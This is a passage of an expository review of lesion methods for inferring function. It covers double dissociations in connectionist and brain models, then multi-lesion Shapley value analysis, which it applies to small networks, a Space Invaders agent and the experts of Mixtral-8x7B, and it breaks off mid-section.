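A likely explanation is that the sub-rule patterns all begin with 1111 or 0000, so a network that gets one wrong will tend to make the same mistake on others. The significance test treats these errors as independent and therefore exaggerates how surprising they are. When Bullinaria and Chater used a parity rule to define the two types of pattern, they found far fewer dissociations than expected by chance. With the full set of patterns, only 12 cases reached the 0.1 level and none reached the 0.01 level. The number of dissociations therefore depends heavily on the task, even before training. Modellers can check for this effect by testing random networks on the same items.

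### Why double dissociations disappear in larger networks

In their 1995 paper, Bullinaria and Chater repeated the work with larger networks. According to Bullinaria, once each contribution had only a small effect on the output, damage no longer impaired regular items more than irregular ones. It affected irregular items first, which left only a single dissociation.

The contribution ratio explains the change. When a few ratios are large, which response fails depends on what the missing unit contributed. When all the ratios are small, damage reduces all the output sums by a similar proportion, so the responses with the narrowest margins fail first.

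Suppose that the output sum is 8 for a rule item and 4 for an exception, that the bias is 0 and that a correct response requires a sum above 2.2. In the small network, unit A contributes 7 to the rule item and 0.5 to the exception, while unit B contributes 0.5 and 3. The large network has the same sums but divides them among many small contributions:

| Lesion | Sum for rule item | Sum for exception |
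|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 |
| Small network, A removed | 1 (error) | 3.5 |
| Small network, B removed | 7.5 | 1 (error) |
| Large network, 30% removed | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Large network, 50% removed | 4 | 2 (error) |
| Large network, 75% removed | 2 (error) | 1 (error) |

Bullinaria and Chater concluded that a distributed network without modules can produce only single dissociations. Bullinaria later acknowledged that failing to find a counterexample is less conclusive than finding one.

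Random lesions can also fail to reveal modules that exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagined an arithmetic network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 for everything else. If an experimenter removes 5 units at random, there is about a 20% chance of damaging the multiplication module but missing the division module. That chance falls to 0.3% for 20 units and to about 2 in 10 million for 50. A large network could therefore have two modules and still show no double dissociation after substantial random damage. A focal lesion would be much more likely to reveal them if units with the same function were next to each other, as they may be in the brain.

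### Concrete and abstract words

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, described a network that seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater's conclusion. It imitated two patients who had different problems with concrete words, such as "cup", and abstract ones, such as "fact":

| Patient | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 36% | 55% |
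| PW | 67% | 13% |

The network came from Plaut and Shallice's work on deep dyslexia and worked out each written word's pronunciation from its meaning. Activation passed from 32 letter units through 10 hidden units to 98 semantic units, then through another 10 hidden units to 61 sound units. The semantic units also exchanged activation with 10 clean-up units, whose feedback moved an approximate meaning towards the exact one. The sound units had their own 10 clean-up units. Plaut and Shallice trained the network on 40 words until it settled on the correct meaning and pronunciation for each.

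They represented concreteness by giving concrete words more active semantic features than abstract ones, and these features tended to occur together. During training, the clean-up connections learned to use some features to restore others, so concrete words developed stronger attractors.

Davies reports that removing 20% of the connections from the letter units to the hidden units severely impaired abstract words but had less effect on concrete ones. This lesion makes the initial approximation of a word's meaning less accurate. The clean-up units can often repair the approximation for a concrete word by using its remaining features to restore the missing ones, but an abstract word has fewer features for them to use. Removing 70% of the connections from the semantic units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more than abstract ones, because concrete words had come to depend on this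 feedback, while abstract words depended more on the direct pathway from the letters.

Each pathway processes both concrete and abstract words, so Plaut's result is a counterexample to the inference as Bullinaria and Chater stated it.

### Different results from the same site

Plaut also compared individual lesions of equal severity. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) explain in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* that damage to the letter pathway mainly impaired abstract words and damage to the clean-up pathway mainly impaired concrete ones, but random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. Two simulated patients with damage to the same pathway could therefore form a double dissociation only because they had lost different connections. Plaut considered this a problem for neuropsychologists who draw conclusions from single patients, because they cannot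 know whether a patient's deficit is typical of the lesion.

Malharin and colleagues tested whether a simpler network would behave the same way. Theirs had 51 letter units connected directly to 113 semantic units, which were also connected to each other. It had no hidden or clean-up units. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, then made ten copies of each network and treated the 100 copies as patients. They removed between 10% and 80% of either the letter-to-meaning connections or the connections among semantic units. They measured each deficit as the distance between the network's semantic pattern and the correct one.

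Damage to the letter-to-meaning connections usually impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, but at every level of damage some networks showed the opposite pattern. Damage to the semantic connections disproportionately impaired only concrete words. Malharin and colleagues concluded that damage to the direct letter-to-meaning connections alone could produce a double dissociation, and that some division of labour had emerged even in this simple network.

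The criterion for a double dissociation was lenient, requiring only that some networks did worse on one type of word and others on the other, by any amount. Distance can also be larger for concrete words because they have more features. If a network loses all the features of a word, the distance is 4 for a word with 16 features but only 2 for a word with 4. This may explain part of the concrete deficit after damage to the semantic connections, though not the abstract deficit after damage to the letter connections.

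Both networks may also have been too small. Plaut's had only 10 units in each hidden and clean-up layer. In Malharin and colleagues' network, each word activated at most four letter units, so losing one connection could remove a large share of a semantic unit's direct input. Measuring the contribution ratios, or repeating the experiments with many more units, would show whether the mixed results from a single site are due to the networks' small size. This objection applies less to the average difference between Plaut's two sites, which has a clear explanation and does not depend on a few unusual lesions.

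In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett attributed the apparent double dissociations in a single-route network to ordinary random variation. If an experimenter applies many random lesions, the differences between the scores on two tasks form a bell curve. Cases from the two tails can look like opposite deficits, even though most lesions impair both tasks to a similar extent.

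### The dispute over the word "module"

Bullinaria accepted Plaut's results but did not think they contradicted his own. He argued that the two lesion sites contribute to the two types of word to different degrees, so the opposite effects of damaging them are not surprising. In his view, he and Plaut disagreed only about whether to call the two sites "modules".

Researchers use the word "module" in different ways. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module is innate, hard-wired and largely closed to information from the rest of the mind. Max Coltheart, one of the founders of cognitive neuropsychology, used a definition that required none of these properties. Bullinaria suggested that modellers would cause less confusion if they avoided the word and simply described their networks.

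His reply explains the average difference between the two sites, but not why different random lesions at one site can have opposite effects. He would have to appeal to the size of the network to explain those. The disagreement is also about more than terminology if the claim is that each task has its own part of the network, because Plaut's two pathways do different things but both serve both types of word.

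Plaut emphasised that the specialisation in his network was "not transparently related" to its structure. In a later piece, *Interpreting double dissociations in connectionist networks*, he asked what a "functional architecture" is. Traditionally, it was taken to be a set of discrete components, each with its own function or type of representation. If that is right, and damage can affect one component while sparing the rest, dissociations can reveal what the components are. The pathways in Plaut's network are discrete, but their division of labour is only a matter of degree, so inferring components from dissociations would wrongly identify one for concrete words and another for abstract ones.

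### A crossover in a distributed network

Bullinaria later found a double dissociation in the network he had used to vary the frequencies of regular and irregular items. The network had no separate pathways and, with 100 hidden units, was much more distributed than the early models. When the irregular items appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, the effects of frequency and regularity nearly balanced each other. Light damage then affected mostly regular items, while heavy damage affected mostly irregular ones.

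With only one form of damage, this reversal would be a resource artefact, because heavier damage lowers both scores. But Bullinaria used two forms, removing hidden units and removing connections, and they impaired the two types of item at different relative rates. These invented scores show how a genuine crossover can result:

| Damage | Frequent irregular items correct | Rare regular items correct |
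|---|---|---|
| Few connections removed | 90% | 60% |
| Many connections removed | 20% | 45% |
| Few hidden units removed | 80% | 35% |
| Many hidden units removed | 10% | 30% |

For each form of damage, the heavier lesion lowers scores more on both types of item. But a network that has lost a few hidden units scores 80% on the first type and 35% on the second, while one that has lost many connections scores 20% and 45%. Each network does better than the other on one type, although neither lesion targeted a part specific to either type.

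Bullinaria and Chater's 1995 conclusion therefore needs an exception, because they had not considered cases in which frequency and regularity work against each other. Bullinaria wondered whether the combination was too contrived to matter in practice, since it requires two closely balanced influences and two forms of damage. But he noted that languages tend to lose or regularise irregular words unless people use them often, so irregularity and high frequency naturally occur together. He recommended investigating each case separately.

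Changing one parameter in opposite directions can also produce a double dissociation in a network. Davies describes experiments in which Kello and colleagues varied the input gain, a number that multiplies the total input to each hidden unit. Low gain left a network better at new items than at exceptions, and high gain did the reverse. Changing the gain has the same effect as scaling the weights into the hidden units. Bullinaria only scaled weights down, which may be one reason he never saw the opposite deficit. High gain disturbs the network without removing any of its parts, so it would be relevant to patients only if an injury or disease could have a similar effect.

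### Comparing deficits with internal structure

In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) removed hidden units one at a time and compared each resulting deficit with what the unit had responded to in the intact network. This comparison tests how well a deficit identifies what the missing part did, which none of the experiments above measured directly.

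They first trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's task, again with 16 hidden units. On average, 4.8 of a network's units impaired the sub-rule more than the rule when removed, and 3.9 impaired the rule more. For another 4.8, the two error rates were within ten percentage points of each other, and removing the remaining 2.6 had no effect. In one network they analysed in detail, three units responded to the sub-rule patterns, and removing any of them impaired the sub-rule more. Ten others each represented a single input digit, and nine of these impaired the rule more when removed. The last three had no interpretable role, and removing them made little difference.

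Their other task was to classify logical arguments by type, using phrases such as "if … then", "or" and "not both … and". The network had nine hidden units. Two of its lesions formed a particularly clear double dissociation:

| Unit removed | Errors on "if … then" | Errors on "or" | Errors on "not both … and" | What the unit responded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 192 | 0 | 0 | "If … then" and "not both … and" |
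| 6 | 0 | 0 | 192 | "Not both … and" |

The deficit correctly showed the role of unit 6, but only half of what unit 5 responded to. Unit 5 was also active for "not both … and", but the network could handle those arguments without it. Someone who relied on the lesions alone would have assigned each unit to one kind of argument and missed the overlap.

Medler and colleagues concluded that a double dissociation requires some specialisation within the network, but that deficits and internal structure do not correspond one to one. Their evidence for the first claim comes from removing single units in small networks, so it does not rule out Bullinaria's crossover, which involved larger lesions and two forms of damage.

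The type of hidden unit may also have influenced the results. Most of the detailed findings come from networks whose hidden units are active only when their total input is close to a particular value. Their activation is near zero for other patterns, so removing them changes little for those patterns. This almost guarantees that removing a selective unit causes a selective deficit. In these logic networks, the variance of a unit's activation, which Medler and colleagues used to measure specialisation, accounted for 81% of the variation in the number of errors after its removal. In a network with ordinary sigmoid units, it accounted for a statistically insignificant 13%. Both estimates are imprecise because each network had only nine units, but the evidence for a close relationship is weak in the kind of network that most modellers use.

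### Whether the inference is still useful

Chater, Bullinaria's former collaborator, argued in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003) that the inference fails even without neural networks. In one of his examples, one person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. It would be wrong to conclude that people have separate digestive systems for the two foods, because their digestion differs only in some small chemical detail.

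This example refutes the claim that the two tasks use different systems, but not the weaker claim that each task has some part of its own. Chater's other examples challenge the weaker claim too. A javelin thrower and a shot putter may get blisters on different parts of the hand, so that each can still do the other's sport but not their own. Both sports use the whole hand, but they put different amounts of pressure on each part. Similarly, both types of word in Plaut's network use both pathways but depend on them to different degrees.

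Backup strategies can also produce a double dissociation. Someone who injures their right hand can no longer write on a blackboard but can still pick fruit with their left. Someone who injures their legs can still write sitting down but can no longer pick fruit. Both tasks normally use the legs and the right hand, and the double dissociation arises only because people can write without using their legs and pick fruit without using their right hand.

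Chater concluded that double dissociation cannot be a general principle for discovering the structure of the mind, but he still thought that patients could provide evidence about particular theories. Even a single dissociation can be important if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it, as when damage to a reading network never impairs its reading of invented words while sparing its reading of real ones.

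Davies accepts that the inference is not logically valid but denies that cognitive neuropsychologists ever relied on it as a logical rule. In his view, they use double dissociations as scientists use any other evidence, to decide which of several explanations is best. Work on networks has added other possible explanations, so researchers can no longer accept a theory with separate modules just because it has no rivals. That theory may still be the most probable explanation or the one that provides the most understanding.

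To show how the evidence can favour one theory, Davies imagines a brain with two locations, left and right. One theory has a single system for both tasks, which occupies the whole brain. The other has two systems, which are equally likely to be spread over the whole brain or to have one location each. He assumes that two patients have a 0.1 probability of showing a double dissociation if the systems have separate locations and the patients' lesions are in different places. If the lesions are in the same place, the probability is 0. If either theory's systems occupy the whole brain, it is 0.001. When nobody knows where the lesions are, and the same place and different places are equally likely, the two-system theory gives

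P(DD) = ½ × 0.001 + ½ × (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0) = 0.0255

where DD is the double dissociation. This is 25.5 times the probability under the single-system theory, so the double dissociation makes the two-system theory 25.5 times as likely relative to its rival as it was before. If scans show that the lesions are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5. Davies concludes that knowing where the lesions are can make a double dissociation stronger evidence for separate systems. This conclusion assumes that the two systems are in the same places in both patients. If they were equally likely to be the other way round in one of them, the ratio would fall back to 25.5.

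The result depends heavily on the rival theory. Davies's single system responds the same way to damage anywhere, but Plaut's network does not. Suppose a theory like Plaut's also gives a probability of 0.1 when the lesions are in different places. The ratio then becomes 0.0505 to 0.1, or about 0.5, so the same evidence would count slightly against the theory with separate systems. Knowing where the lesions are would not help, because Plaut's theory also predicts opposite deficits from different sites. Davies warns that evidence favouring a theory over one rival may not favour it over others.

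Experiments with networks can provide estimates to replace the invented probabilities. Davies cites a study by Plunkett and Bandelow, who trained a network with a single route to produce English plurals and past tenses. They then applied 13,720 random lesions, each of which removed 1% of the connections. By their strictest definition, 126 lesions impaired irregular verbs but not regular ones, and only one did the reverse. If two patients had random lesions of this kind, the probability that they would form a double dissociation would be

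2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

This suggests that a double dissociation would be strong evidence against a single route, but a fair comparison would also require the probability of finding one in a network with two routes. Neuropsychologists don't select patients at random, and as Bullinaria observed, the patients with the clearest dissociations become the best known. In a search through 1,000 patients with such lesions, the chance of finding at least one with the rare deficit is about 7%, and finding one with the common deficit is almost certain. A double dissociation that seems almost impossible in two random patients can therefore be fairly unsurprising in two patients selected from a large group.

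Plunkett and Bandelow suggested comparing how often each deficit occurs. Their single-route network produced one deficit more than 100 times as often as the other, whereas a theory with separate routes does not require either to be more common. Reporting how many patients have each deficit would therefore be more informative than reporting one striking pair.

In research on reading, competing theories can explain the same double dissociation. Coltheart and colleagues built a computer model with one route for known words and another for pronunciation rules. Damaging either route produces the corresponding dyslexia. The rival triangle model also has two routes, one from spelling directly to sound and one through meaning. Its direct route can learn both exceptions and invented words, so it does not need a separate part for each. According to the model's supporters, people differ in how much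 they rely on the route through meaning, and those who rely on it heavily develop surface dyslexia when they lose it.

This explains why some patients with impaired knowledge of meanings misread exceptions while others read them normally. Coltheart objected that the explanation is circular, because usually nobody knows how much a patient relied on each route before the injury.

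## Single lesions compared with lesions in many combinations

A double dissociation is a single-lesion design because its two lesions are in different patients or different copies of a network. In a single-lesion design, experimenters damage one element at a time. They can test every element of a network this way and still miss how the elements depend on each other, for example when two units can each make up for the loss of the other. In a multi-lesion design, experimenters damage many different combinations of elements, which takes far more tests but can reveal these dependencies.

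### Single lesions in systems with known workings

One way to check a method is to try it on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, chose the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and games consoles. They used a simulation that reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors, and ran three games on it: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then lesioned every transistor in turn and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game:

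| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one too many.)

By the usual logic of dissociation, 186 transistors would count as specialised for a particular game, and some of them might be "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple operations that many programs use, such as adding binary digits. A lesion that stops only one game shows something about how that game starts up, and the result is unlikely to carry over to a fourth game.

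The form of damage may also have affected the counts. Jonas and Kording described removing transistors, but they forced each one to stay on. A transistor stuck on can send a wrong signal to the rest of the circuit, so some failures may have come from that signal rather than from the loss of the transistor's normal function.

The main problem was the choice of tasks, and testing combinations of transistors would not have solved it. Starting a game uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation.

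Lesions in brains are also hard to interpret because they reduce activity in regions that depend on the damaged one for input. In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* (2000), Young, Hilgetag and Scannell simulated damage to a network modelled on the connections between the cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. They examined where activity fell and applied each conventional form of inference to these losses. Every form, including double dissociation, readily led to functions being assigned to the wrong structures.

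Suppose that region B does task 1 but gets most of its input from region A, and that region D does task 2 but gets most of its input from region C. A lesion in A then impairs only task 1, and a lesion in C impairs only task 2. This is a perfect double dissociation, but it wrongly suggests that A and C do the tasks. The example violates what Farah called the locality assumption, that intact regions keep working as they did before the injury.

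Young and colleagues proposed a more formal method of inferring function from lesions, which also requires knowing how the structures are connected. In a simple network, this method correctly identified which structures contributed to which functions.

### Lesions that cancel each other

That simple network reproduced the paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second lesion restores performance lost to a first, so single lesions cannot reveal it. In 1966 James Sprague removed visual cortex on one side of cats' brains, and the cats then ignored objects on the opposite side. They responded to these objects again after he also removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the undamaged side. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) describes one theory, that the first lesion leaves a region too strongly inhibited by a competing region and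 the second removes the source of the inhibition. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell had already reproduced such effects in models and used them to explain why single and double dissociations are unreliable.

The smallest possible example has two elements, a and b. Performance is 100 except when only b remains:

| Elements present | Performance |
|---|---|
| a and b | 100 |
| a only | 100 |
| b only | 0 |
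| Neither | 100 |

Here b interferes with the task, and a suppresses the interference. Removing a alone lowers the score by 100 points, but removing b alone or both together does not lower it. The system needs a only because b is there, so someone who tested only single lesions would wrongly conclude that the task itself depends on a and that b is irrelevant.

### Fitting contributions to many lesions

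Ten elements can be damaged in 1,024 possible combinations, and each additional element doubles the number. Experimenters therefore usually test a sample and need to summarise the results. In Functional Contribution Analysis, they look for one number per element that, together with a single curve, predicts performance after any lesion. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) used this method to question the single lesions traditional in neuroscience, and concluded that even simple neural systems must be studied with many combinations of damage. *Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, 2000) described the method's direct forerunner, the Performance Prediction Algorithm.

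The algorithm represents a lesion by a list m, which has a 1 for every intact unit and a 0 for every damaged one. Its prediction is

predicted performance = f(m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + … + mₙcₙ)

where c₁ to cₙ are the contributions of the n units and f is the performance function. These contributions are different from those read off weights and activations, because they are fitted to the results of lesions. They can be negative, and their absolute values add up to 1. The function f can have any smooth shape as long as it never falls when its input rises.

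The procedure has six steps:

1. Damage the network in many different combinations, and record each performance p as a fraction of the intact network's performance.
2. Give the units random contributions.
3. Keep the contributions fixed and find the never-falling curve f that best fits the recorded performances, then smooth it.
4. Keep f fixed and adjust the contributions to reduce the average of (predicted performance − p)².
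5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error stops falling.
6. Predict the effects of lesions that were not used in the fitting, and compare the predictions with the results.

Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin first tried the algorithm on a network of ten units that they had designed to be difficult to analyse. Some units were redundant, one sent feedback to others, and two could together switch another on. Single lesions failed to show that three redundant units mattered. Correlating each unit's activity with performance gave a high score to a unit that had no influence on the result. The algorithm correctly identified the importance of every unit from 64 of the 1,024 combinations of lesions. For 230 combinations in a separate test set, the correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.9978.

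They then applied it to three networks that had evolved to control simulated agents searching for food. On 100 test lesions for each network, the correlations were 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967. Earlier analyses had shown that each network had a "command neuron", a unit that switches the agent between two modes of behaviour. This unit received a high contribution in all three networks. Units that control movement received contributions near zero in the one network that did not use feedback from them.

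These correlations are high partly because the test lesions ranged from almost no damage to almost complete destruction. Any reasonable method would predict good performance at one extreme and bad performance at the other. A harder test would use lesions that all remove the same number of units.

The algorithm can also represent the two-element case exactly. If a has a contribution of 0.5 and b has −0.5, the inputs to f are as follows:

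| Elements present | Input to f | Required performance |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | 1 |
| a only | 0.5 | 1 |
| b only | −0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

A curve that rises from 0 to 1 between −0.5 and 0 and then stays flat fits all four cases.

However, the algorithm cannot represent every paradoxical effect. Suppose that removing either of two elements abolishes performance but removing both restores it. Since f never decreases as its input increases, an element whose removal does harm must have a positive contribution. Removing both elements therefore lowers the input to f more than removing either one, so the algorithm wrongly predicts that the double lesion is at least as harmful as either single lesion.

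### The Shapley value

*Causal localization of neural function* (Keinan, Hilgetag and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, a method that does not assume any such curve. It is based on the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to a problem in game theory, how to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. In a lesion study, the members are the elements of the network and the winnings are its performance.

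Let v(S) be the network's performance when only the elements in the set S are intact. The gain from adding element i to this set is

Δᵢ(S) = v(S with i) − v(S)

Now imagine starting with no intact elements and restoring them one by one in some order. Each element produces a gain or loss when it joins those already restored. Its Shapley value is its average gain over all possible orders:

γᵢ = (1 / n!) × the sum of Δᵢ over all n! orders

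In the two-element case there are only two orders:

| Order | Gain when a joins | Gain when b joins |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| b, then a | 100 − 0 = 100 | 0 − 100 = −100 |
| Average | +50 | −50 |

The Shapley value of a is +50 and that of b is −50. The negative value shows that b is harmful in some circumstances, which removing b alone did not reveal.

The Shapley value is the only method of division that meets four conditions:

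- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the performance of the intact network and its performance when every element is missing.
- Symmetry: two elements that make the same difference to every combination have equal values.
- Null player: an element that never makes a difference has a value of zero.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two other scores, an element's value for the total is the sum of its values for the two parts.

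Efficiency follows from the definition because, in any order, the gains take the network from its fully damaged score to its intact score, so they add up to the difference. In the two-element case both scores are 100, so the values add up to zero. Many descriptions leave out the fully damaged score because games usually start from zero, but a fully damaged network can have a nonzero score.

In a network with one hidden layer, a hidden unit adds the same amount to an output sum whichever other units are present, so its Shapley value for that sum is its weight times its activation. The Shapley value differs from this product if the score is the output after the sigmoid. In the four-unit example, with units 2 and 4 left in place, the Shapley values of units 1 and 3 are 0.50 and 0.19, which add up to the 0.69 lost when both are removed.

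Nineteen elements have about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ possible orders, too many to test, so experimenters estimate the values from a random sample. The standard error of an estimate is s / √k, where s is the standard deviation of the element's gains and k is the number of sampled orders. In the two-element case, a's gain is either 0 or 100, so s is 50. A sample of 100 orders gives a standard error of 5, and a sample of 1,000 gives 1.6. An element whose effect varies greatly with which other elements are damaged needs a larger sample for the same precision.

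*Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (2004) applied this kind of method to experiments on spatial attention in cats, in which researchers had removed or temporarily deactivated brain regions. Stroke patients are harder to study because many combinations of damage never occur. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues used a separate predictor to estimate the scores for the missing combinations in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (2016). The predictor's accuracy limits the accuracy of Shapley values calculated this way.

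### A network that plays Space Invaders

Artificial networks avoid this problem because an experimenter can test any combination. Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single and multiple lesions in a small network that plays Space Invaders, a video game in which the player shoots descending aliens and avoids their fire. They wanted a network whose structure nobody had designed, so they used an evolutionary algorithm that changes weights and also adds and removes units and connections. They ran it 32 times and chose the network with the highest score.

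A separate program compressed each frame of the game into six numbers. The network received the numbers for two frames, so that its input would show which way shots were moving, and chose one of six actions. It had 19 units, of which 12 were inputs and six were outputs, and 51 connections. Fakhar and Hilgetag labelled the input units with negative numbers, which don't represent activations or weights.

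The chosen network had scored 1,300 points during evolution but averaged only 337 in later games. People average 1,652, and random play scores 148. The network had still learned something about the game, because its average fell to 175 with random input and to 129 with shuffled weights.

A lesioned connection passed on no signal, and a lesioned unit had all its incoming and outgoing connections lesioned. The network was not retrained after the damage. For each single lesion, the damaged network played 512 sets of 16 games. The Shapley values were calculated from 1,000 sampled orders of the units and 1,000 of the connections, which produced about 70,000 combinations of damage.

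Removing input unit −1 or −9 did more harm than removing any other single unit. Removing most other units one at a time had little effect, and removing input unit −5 or output unit 4 improved the score. The single connection whose removal did the most harm was a self-loop that fed output unit 0's activation back to itself, rather than a connection from either of the two important inputs.

These results seem contradictory. Removing unit 0 with all 11 of its connections, including the self-loop, hardly affected the score, while removing the self-loop alone did more damage than removing any other connection. The Shapley values were different:

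| Element | Effect of removing it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 0 | Little | Highest of all units |
| Self-loop from unit 0 to itself | Largest loss for any connection | Highest of all connections |
| Input unit −4 | Little | Negative |
| Connection from −4 to 0 | Little | Negative |

Fakhar and Hilgetag then measured how each pair of connections interacted. For connections i and j, the interaction is

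I = γ(i and j together) − γ(i without j) − γ(j without i)

The first term is the Shapley value of the pair when the experimenter always removes or restores both connections together. The other two terms are the values of each connection when its partner is missing. The interaction is positive if the pair contributes more than the sum of the two separate values, and negative if the connections overlap in function. In the two-element case, the pair's value is 0, the value of b without a is −100 and the value of a without b is 0, so the interaction is +100. In the network, the largest positive interaction was between the self-loop and the connection from −4 to 0.

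The experimenters had to look at the network's activity during play to explain this interaction. Unit 0 stands for "no action". Input unit −4 tends to activate it, but its inhibitory self-loop keeps its activation low, so the network usually chooses another action. Unit 4 represents one of the most frequent of these and receives much of its activation from input unit −1. The activities of −1 and −4 are negatively correlated, so unit 4 weakens as the signal to unit 0 gets stronger. Without the self-loop, unit 0 becomes the most active output, and the agent stops acting.

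| Self-loop | Connection from −4 to 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Plays normally |
| Removed | Intact | Often does nothing |
| Intact | Removed | Plays normally |
| Removed | Removed | Plays normally |

This is the same pattern as in the two-element case, with the self-loop as a and the input as b. Once the self-loop is lost, severing the input restores performance, because nothing then drives unit 0 strongly enough for the network to choose "no action". Removing unit 0 entirely removes both the self-loop and the harmful input, so it does no damage either. Fakhar and Hilgetag noted that deleting the input would have been simpler than adding a loop to counteract it. The paradoxical effect arose because the evolved network kept both.

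This account explains the results for connections better than those for units. A lesion to unit 0 always removes both the self-loop and the harmful input, which should make little difference, so the mechanism does not explain why unit 0 has the highest Shapley value of all units. Unit 0 must be useful when some of the other units are missing, but Fakhar and Hilgetag did not show how. It is also unclear how the self-loop suppresses the unit, because they report that unit 0 responds to the largest of its weighted inputs instead of their sum, and adding a negative input cannot lower a maximum. They also did not explain why severing the connection from −1 to unit 4 lowered the score but removing unit 4 altogether raised it.

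Their interpretation of the Shapley values depends on the score of a fully damaged network. They state that the values add up to the intact score of 337, so a value of 80 represents about 24% of performance. According to the efficiency condition, the values should add up to 337 minus the score with every element removed, a score they do not report. The two totals are equal only if that score is zero, which is possible because a network with no working connections would always choose the same action and would score nothing if that action never fired a shot. But if it scored 129, like the network with shuffled weights, the values would add up to only 208, and a value of 80 would represent 38%.

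One of their control analyses also suggests a baseline above zero. They expected no connection to contribute anything when the network received random input, because its average score would stay at the baseline whatever they removed. This is correct if the analysis subtracts the baseline. If the values had to add up to the whole score of 175, they could not all be zero. The missing baseline makes the percentages uncertain, but it does not affect the ranking because it shifts all the values by the same amount.

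Fakhar and Hilgetag also calculated how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the activities of all the units. Lesions that changed the correlations more also tended to lower the score more, but the size of the change was unrelated to the Shapley values. In their view, the agreement between the change in correlations and the drop in score gives false confidence in single lesions. This agreement is unsurprising, since both measures describe the same damaged networks.

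Fakhar and Hilgetag concluded that researchers should use single lesions less for mapping functions and more for testing specific hypotheses. Their results support this advice but come from only one network with 19 units. In a network where every connection has a small effect, removing a single self-loop would be unlikely to stop play. They left open how often such arrangements occur in larger networks. They also measured interactions less precisely, sampling 100 orders instead of 1,000, and the number of paradoxical effects they found depended on an arbitrary threshold.

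### From small classifiers to a language model

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the method to much larger networks. They began with handwritten-digit classifiers with a single hidden layer of 5 to 200 units. They trained each design ten times without regularisation and ten times each with L1 and L2 regularisation, which penalise large weights.

In networks with 200 hidden units, they ranked the units by Shapley value and removed those at either end of the ranking:

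| Training | After removing the top 40 units | After removing the bottom 160 units |
|---|---|---|
| With L1 or L2 | Accuracy falls to chance | No loss |
| Without regularisation | Accuracy falls to 50% | Slight loss |

Regularisation had concentrated the computation in a few units, many of which helped to recognise several digits. Networks trained without it spread the computation over more units, so losing the most important ones did less damage. This qualifies Bullinaria's advice to use networks with many more units than necessary, since extra units make a network more robust only if the network learns to use them.

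To measure this, Dixit and colleagues squared each unit's Shapley value, divided it by the total of all the squares to get a share pᵢ, and calculated

D = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n

D is 1 if all units contribute equally and 0 if only one unit contributes. It fell as the networks grew, especially with regularisation. But D measures how evenly contributions are spread relative to the size of the network, so it can fall even when more units contribute. A network of 200 units with a D of 0.9 has the equivalent of about 118 equal contributors, compared with 50 in a network of 50 units with a D of 1.

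The common assumption that units with large weights are important held better in some networks than in others. In unregularised networks with up to about 50 hidden units, a unit's average absolute weight had almost no correlation with its Shapley value. The correlation was higher in larger networks and in those trained with regularisation, particularly L1. A ranking by weights may therefore work in one network and fail in another with the same design.

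The largest network was Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that Dixit and colleagues describe as having 56 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers contains eight subnetworks called experts, and a router selects two of them for each token. The experimenters treated the 256 experts as the elements and lesioned an expert by omitting its output from the calculation. They stored the model's weights at reduced precision to save time.

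They scored the model on nine tasks. Three were adding seven-digit numbers, subtracting seven-digit numbers and multiplying four-digit numbers, with 30 problems each. In five others, one each for English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, the model had to identify the language of 15 sentences. In the last, it had to name the capitals of countries, though the paper gives the number of countries as 20 in one place and 30 in another. The intact model scored about 90% on addition and subtraction, 55% on multiplication and 70% on capitals. Its only errors in identifying languages were four Spanish sentences that it mistook for Latin.

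There are about 10⁷⁷ possible combinations of 256 experts. Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orderings of the experts, which involve up to 256,000 combinations. The calculation took just under nine days on one A100, a graphics processor for data centres. Lesioning each expert on its own would require only 256 combinations.

Experts in the early layers were important for all the tasks. In later layers, the pattern of contributions was similar only for related tasks. Arithmetic depended heavily on the middle layers, while recalling capitals depended mostly on the first and last layers. One expert in an early layer had a far higher value than the others in that layer. Removing it reduced average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven together made no significant difference.

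Dixit and colleagues then checked the ranking on tasks that they had not used to calculate it. GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 mathematical word problems for schoolchildren, on which the intact model scored about 65%. They removed experts according to their Shapley values for the arithmetic tasks:

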